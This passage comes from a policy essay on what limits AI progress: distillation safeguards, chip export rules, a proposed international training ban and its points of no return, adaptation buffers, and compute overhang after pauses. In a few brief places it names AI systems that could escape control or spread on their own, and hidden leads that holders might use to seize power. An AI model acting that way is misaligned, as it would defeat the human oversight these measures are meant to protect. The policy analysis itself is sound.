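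American developers have made distillation harder. In September, Anthropic announced that it had linked almost 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot denies that its Kimi K3 model owes its performance to distillation and credits design changes instead.

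People familiar with the companies told Reuters (via The Business Times) that these measures were working. Z.AI missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had improved. The chip rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then not appear until mid-2027.

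Suppose an open-weight developer's new models are always four months behind the frontier at release. If it releases a model every six months, its best model is seven months behind on average, and ten months behind just before the next release. If it releases only one a year, the average rises to ten months and the maximum to 16. The lag of open-weight models as a group would grow less if other developers released open-weight models in between.

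The reports come from unnamed sources, and developers that are behind schedule have a reason to blame outside pressure. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, while GLM-5.5 was late, and says the smaller model's new design lets it match models several times its size. Moonshot has reportedly started to distil models from Google and Meta because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to distil. If that is true, safeguards against distillation work well only when every leading developer has them.

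Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by VOA, expects limits on distillation to have an effect sooner than the chip rule, because developers use other models' answers mainly in the later stages of training. The chip rule would matter more for the next generation of flagship models, which need large pretraining runs. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and leading American models to widen at first, but he thinks switching to Chinese chips could make Chinese developers less vulnerable to such rules in the longer term.

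That switch will be hard. One of Huawei's upcoming chips can do only a twenty-fifth as many low-precision operations a second as Nvidia's Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Tom's Hardware estimates that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, but does not explain how. Even if that estimate is right, one of the strictest sets of controls so far would have added only a few months to the lag.

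### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Barnett considers a much more ambitious restriction, in which governments agree to stop the development of more dangerous AI. They would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute and move nearly all AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also restrict research that makes models more capable or training more efficient, and check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models.

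The plan concentrates on training because training a model is far easier to detect than running or storing one. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If a dangerous model already existed, its owner could claim to have deleted it, but nobody knows how to prove that no copy remains.

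Barnett identifies 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to impose such a ban, and sorts them into four groups:

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments lose control of the hardware | | They can't find existing chips, or can't track new ones | Developers get around the monitoring of chips |
| The limit on training stops working | Algorithms keep improving, or new designs and longer reasoning replace large training runs | Developers train across many small clusters, or restrictions on research fail | |
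| Catastrophically dangerous models exist | Someone develops one, releases one, or releases one that can survive and spread on its own | | |
| Restraint becomes politically impossible | | Society depends on AI, or power spreads among more countries | AI companies gain influence, states refuse inspections, or nobody enforces the rules |

The five ways that are almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy but can't reliably destroy. Chips are in the middle because inspectors could still find them with enough effort and political support. Most of the reversible ways are decisions, such as a government's refusal to let inspectors in, which a later government could change.

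Problems in one group can make those in another worse. For example, if many chips are missing from official records, better algorithms are more dangerous, because someone could secretly train AI on those chips. If AI learns to do AI research, restrictions on human researchers achieve much less. Barnett adds that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so he wants governments to start early on measures that keep the option open, such as tracking chips, building location checks into new ones and keeping chip production in few hands. He also suggests that companies rent out computing power instead of selling chips to small buyers. The November rule shows the advantage of this, because governments can cut off a rented chip but would have to find and seize a purchased one.

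The sorting is Barnett's judgment, and he works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. The argument also depends on what a government wants. A government that relied on lawsuits or company safety reports would need much less of this monitoring, as Barnett acknowledges, but would also be much less sure of preventing a disaster. His strongest point is about copying. If a closed model turned out to be catastrophically dangerous and open-weight developers stayed behind by the measured four to eight months, governments would have about that long to prevent the release of an equivalent.

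### The American nuclear monopoly

The US tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. Its monopoly lasted only four years despite extreme secrecy, ending when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Soviet scientists knew that a bomb was possible, and spies gave them details of the American design. AI developers who try to keep a lead face the same two problems.

But nuclear weapons spread slowly after that, and only nine countries have them today. One reason, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, is that the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that governments could control to some extent. Even so, that control required a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

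AI has a similar bottleneck in the chips for large training runs, which only a few factories make. But once a model exists, copying it takes only a hard drive, whereas every new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium. Training is also harder to detect. A nuclear test leaves radioactive traces, which is how the US learned of the Soviet bomb within weeks, but a training run leaves nothing that other countries can easily detect from far away. And millions of people and businesses want AI for ordinary work, so a strict ban would mean giving up far more than keeping uranium from the public does.

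The compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, so a permanent ban on that ability would have to become increasingly intrusive even as it became less effective. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner contrasts this with the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, which has not kept falling. If it had, inspectors would at first have watched a few enrichment plants and eventually anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium.

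Toner therefore argues that export controls can limit who can build the clusters needed for the newest models, because those clusters will always be large by the standards of their day. But the controls can't permanently keep terrorists from getting AI with a fixed level of ability, such as enough to help a beginner make a dangerous virus. She thinks monitoring features in chips could help the US and China check compliance with an agreement on frontier AI, but doubts they would do much against terrorists.

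### Using the delay to prepare

Toner proposes that governments treat the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which they know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee an ability and ends when it is widely available:

buffer = warning before the ability appears + capability lag

Suppose hospitals need 12 months to replace vulnerable software, and open-weight models are six months behind frontier models. If nobody sees the danger until a frontier model can exploit the software, half the work will be unfinished when attackers get an open-weight model that can do the same. If tests give three months' warning and open-weight developers delay release by three months, the hospitals will have the 12 months they need. Toner supports limited delays of this kind.

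She gives examples of how to use the time, though she stresses that she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. For cyberattacks, governments could help operators of power grids and other critical systems improve their security and plan how to recover from a major attack. For biological weapons, they could screen orders of synthetic DNA, monitor diseases more closely, and stockpile protective equipment. Many of these measures don't require AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends adaptation for similar reasons. It argues that controlling the spread of AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such controls also block beneficial uses.

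Better AI can help defenders more against some dangers than others. A head start with the newest model helps them repair software flaws, but Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Preparing for biological attacks therefore has to rely more on physical defences, which take a long time to build.

Restrictions on AI no longer delay some attacks, because open-weight models can already carry them out. Epoch AI reported in October that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could attack the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. It produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Browser makers can deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, but many organisations take weeks to install an available update.

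Toner admits the approach could fail. AI might advance so fast that several new dangers arrive at once, or someone might discover a technique that makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking. In the second case there would be no lag. She also limits her argument to misuse. People have long experience of adapting to criminals with better tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves, so she is much less confident that adaptation would work against loss of control.

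## How the limits combine and what happens when one ends

While a limit holds, other things that AI depends on keep improving. This creates an overhang of unused potential that people can release quickly once the limit ends. During a ban on large training runs, chips get cheaper and researchers collect ideas they can't yet try at full scale. While AI is expensive, businesses and criminals find uses that would be profitable at a lower price. While AI is unreliable, companies connect it to their files and payment systems, so a more dependable model could take over work immediately.

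The size of the overhang after a stall depends on what caused the stall. A chip shortage leaves little spare compute. A market crash may leave plenty of chips but nobody willing to pay for a large training run. If developers have run out of ideas, compute can keep growing, and whoever finds a better design can use all of it at once.

### A three-year ban on larger training runs

Suppose governments ban training runs larger than today's for three years, then lift the ban completely, and a developer spends as much on its first new run as it would have spent before the ban. Genewein and colleagues project that chips and algorithms together will improve fourfold each year. At that rate, the same money would buy 4³ = 64 times as much effective compute after the ban. If only the chips improve, by 1.5 times a year, it would buy 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 times as much.

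Effective compute normally grows about tenfold a year, because developers also raise their budgets. A gain can therefore be converted into months of ordinary progress:

months = 12 × log10(gain)

| What improves during the ban | Yearly gain | Gain after three years | Ordinary progress it equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 1.5-fold | 3.4-fold | 6 months |
| Chips, and algorithms at about half their usual pace | 2.5-fold | 16-fold | 14 months |
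| Chips and algorithms | 4-fold | 64-fold | 22 months |
| Chips and algorithms, while budgets double yearly | 8-fold | 512-fold | 33 months |

Without the ban, the gain would have been 1,000-fold, so in every row developers end up behind where they would have been. The danger is the speed, because in the 64-fold case nearly two years of progress could arrive in the few months it takes to train a model.

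A commenter on the essay *Against argument from overhang risk* calculates a 32,000-fold gain over three years, assuming that chips and algorithms each improve 64-fold and that budgets double every year (64 × 64 × 8). The chip figure is much too high because it assumes a new generation of Nvidia graphics cards every year, when they have come about every two years.

Whether the gain is nearer 3.4 or 64 depends on whether algorithms can improve without large experiments. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* predicts that a pause would slow algorithmic progress only very slightly. If the largest runs were banned, researchers could still try ideas on small models, and hobbyists could keep finding ways to run existing models faster. In Whitfill and colleagues' compute-slowdown model, algorithms also keep improving as long as developers' compute for experiments keeps growing.

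However, AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that some improvements work, or become worthwhile, only at large scale. Developers also learn from each big run how to do the next one. A run of 10^28 operations would probably go better if the developer had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier, though nobody knows how much better. A ban on only the largest runs would therefore probably produce a gain between the extremes. A ban that also covered research, as Barnett proposes, would bring the gain much closer to 3.4.

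### Whether pauses cause dangerous jumps

History offers few examples of such jumps. For *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where something external stopped progress, the technology's inputs kept improving, and progress then caught up with its old trend.

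The closest example was the land speed record. Progress nearly stopped between 1939 and 1963 because the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. When drivers put them in cars, the record rose very fast for two years, but it didn't quite reach the old trend and then stalled again.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why such cases are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, US scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and when they resumed a year later, they had to follow strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and talented people. And if AI companies buy fewer chips, chipmakers have less reason to improve them.

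In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, the LessWrong discussion of this study, a critic offered a counterexample. Treaties limited battleship building between the world wars, while aircraft kept improving. The US then entered World War II with seven large aircraft carriers and built 27 more by 1945. The study's author replied that the available data on navies was unreliable and that fleets grow mainly because of the international situation. Another commenter added that the US would have built many ships in any war with Japan. The carriers are therefore weak evidence that the treaties caused a jump. But a pause in AI could also end in a crisis between rivals, when governments would be willing to spend far more than before.

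More seriously, the study doesn't count how many of its graphs contained an externally imposed pause, so readers can't tell how often such pauses end without a jump. AI may also differ from most technologies because it depends heavily on an input, computation, that gets cheaper anyway. Critics of *Against argument from overhang risk* note that people would still buy chips to run existing models. That seems right for a ban on training alone, but not for a crash in demand for AI, since data centres now account for most of Nvidia's sales.

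The evidence of catching up is better for stalls with technical causes. Progress in optical cables once slowed because the next generation needed three new technologies to work together. When engineers had all three, performance quickly returned to its old trend. AI Impacts excludes this case because it didn't involve a ban, but the case is a good precedent for a stall caused by a lack of ideas.

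A jump in capability when a limit ends isn't necessarily worse than steady progress. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts. It starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. A 12-month pause at the beginning lowers that chance by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything about safety, because developers come back with more compute and so spend less time at the later, more dangerous levels. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because people spend it living with a more dangerous AI.

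This result depends on the assumption that each step up in ability is equally risky no matter how fast developers take it. Anyone worried about overhang would reject that assumption, because a faster step leaves less time to test the new model.

The disagreement matters most for long pauses. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed Plan A, which would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under Plan A, the US and China would restrain AI development but keep building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that compute would grow 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. It uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without this growth would take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less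 than a day if it broke down in 2040.

These numbers depend heavily on the estimate. In Gan's model, quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research. On that assumption, the year would shrink to about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. Governments would still have too little time to respond in either case.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a remedy from Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A. If the deal broke down, the parties would destroy all compute built since it began. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or both could build theirs in third countries. Destroying the compute would remove the spare chips but not the ideas researchers had collected. Without such a remedy, governments might never dare to end a pause, as *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* warns, because each extra year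 would make the expected jump bigger.

### How a plateau could leave society unprepared

In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear*, Leicht (2024) suggests that politicians may lose interest in regulating AI during a plateau. Companies might then press them to remove safeguards so that progress can resume, and officials might distrust new proposals from people whose earlier warnings had seemed exaggerated. If funding for safety work and government expertise also falls, few people will be ready when progress restarts.

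AI keeps spreading while its capabilities are stalled. Early chatbots made many mistakes, but little depended on them. After a plateau of several years, a new model could go straight into hospitals, banks and government offices that already use AI, and its early faults would do far more damage. If it had a new design, safety methods developed for older models might not work on it.

Public interest may depend less on technical progress than Leicht assumes. People would still notice lost jobs, fraud and new data centres during a plateau, and American voters' rejection of data centres in November 2026 suggests that local harms can move them to act. But opposition to a data centre doesn't give a regulator the skills to test a new model. It is therefore sensible, as Leicht advises, for governments to build lasting expertise instead of writing rules for one expected course of progress, and for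 advocates to say openly that a plateau is possible.

Political conditions may not be at their worst when the overhang is largest, because a market crash that made politicians lose interest would also reduce spending on chips. A plateau is more dangerous if AI sells well, so chip production keeps growing, while the best models seem to have stopped improving.

### Four combinations

AI that is stalled but cheap would spread the same abilities almost everywhere. Genewein and colleagues call this "Cognitive Industrialization", in which what today's AI can do becomes a commodity with interchangeable suppliers. One of their examples is translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, which almost anyone could eventually afford. The main risks are job losses and misuse by many people, though defenders would know which abilities to prepare for.

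The stall would probably end before the low prices do, since cheap compute lets more people try new designs and prices rarely go back up for long. Falling prices can make it hard to tell when the stall has ended, because they raise the scores achievable on a fixed budget even when the best models are no better. A clearer sign is a model that succeeds at tasks where earlier ones failed no matter how much was spent.

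If AI is both expensive and restricted, power is likely to become more concentrated, because anyone who overcomes one barrier still faces the other. A small country might persuade a developer to give it access but be unable to pay for enough copies to make a difference.

For most abilities, the restriction would probably end before the high price does. Open-weight models have usually caught up within four to eight months, whereas a 100-fold price fall takes two to three years if prices fall five- to tenfold a year. A rival or open-weight model matching the restricted one in independent tests would show that the restriction had ended. At first this would mostly help large companies and governments, which can afford the price. The price can also fall first, as it did for Anthropic's best cyber abilities.

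AI that is unreliable and widely available favours accidents and misuse that people can retry. Zhuo and colleagues add that an agent can carry on from a partly successful attack, so even some failed attempts bring an attacker closer to success. The developer of an open-weight model also can't update the safeguards in copies people have already downloaded.

Since nobody can recall those copies, the unreliability would have to end first. Agents that succeed every time they repeat a long task, or that finish real work with far fewer human interventions, would be better evidence of this than average scores, which are a poor way to detect it. More reliable agents would cause fewer accidents per task, but they would also help criminals with attacks where a single failure used to give them away.

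When AI is restricted but still advancing, its holders can build a hidden lead. Outsiders may believe progress has stalled, while the holders have systems that could help them seize power or that could escape their control. A country that cheated on an international pause could build the same kind of lead.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that is six months behind when both sides agree to pause. It would need 12 months to catch up with the leader if it cheated immediately, but only 5.7 months if it waited two years, because its stock of chips would have kept growing. The other side would then have less time to respond, so it would need more monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months, or 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. These dates depend on assumed costs and benefits, but it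 is plausible that any pause becomes harder to enforce over time if both sides keep adding chips.

Here the restriction would probably end before the progress does, through a leak, a rival's discovery or the holder's decision to use what it has. One warning sign would be results that nobody can reproduce with a public model, such as the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December. Another would be developers spending more and more on training while their public models hardly improve, because in a real stall that spending should eventually level off.

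### Gradual and sudden endings

High prices usually come down gradually and in public. A fivefold fall over a year is about 13% a month, so anyone who follows price lists can estimate when a given use will become affordable. The effects can still be abrupt, because at that rate an agent that costs $25 an hour, compared with $20 for a worker, will cost $19 two months later.

A leak comes without such notice, and so does a new training method that makes existing models much more capable. A better method requires no new chips or data centres, so inspectors would have little to see.

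A gradual improvement in reliability can abruptly change how people use AI once it passes a threshold. Suppose a company pays $30 to check each piece of an agent's work, and a mistake that gets through costs it $1,000. Checking is worthwhile as long as the agent gets more than 3% of its work wrong. If the error rate falls from 4% to 2%, the company saves money by not checking. Over 100,000 tasks, the number of mistakes that reach customers then rises from almost none to 2,000, even though the agent makes half as many mistakes as before.

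Legal limits can end suddenly or gradually. AI Impacts notes that a ceiling on training compute could disappear suddenly if it expired, a court struck it down, or a government abandoned it after a rival's breakthrough. It suggests raising the ceiling gradually instead. If effective compute could grow by 21% a month, the ordinary pace of progress, developers would take about 22 months to use up a 64-fold overhang. Regulators can count chips but can't easily measure how much algorithms have improved, so they would have to hold raw compute to a slower rate of growth.
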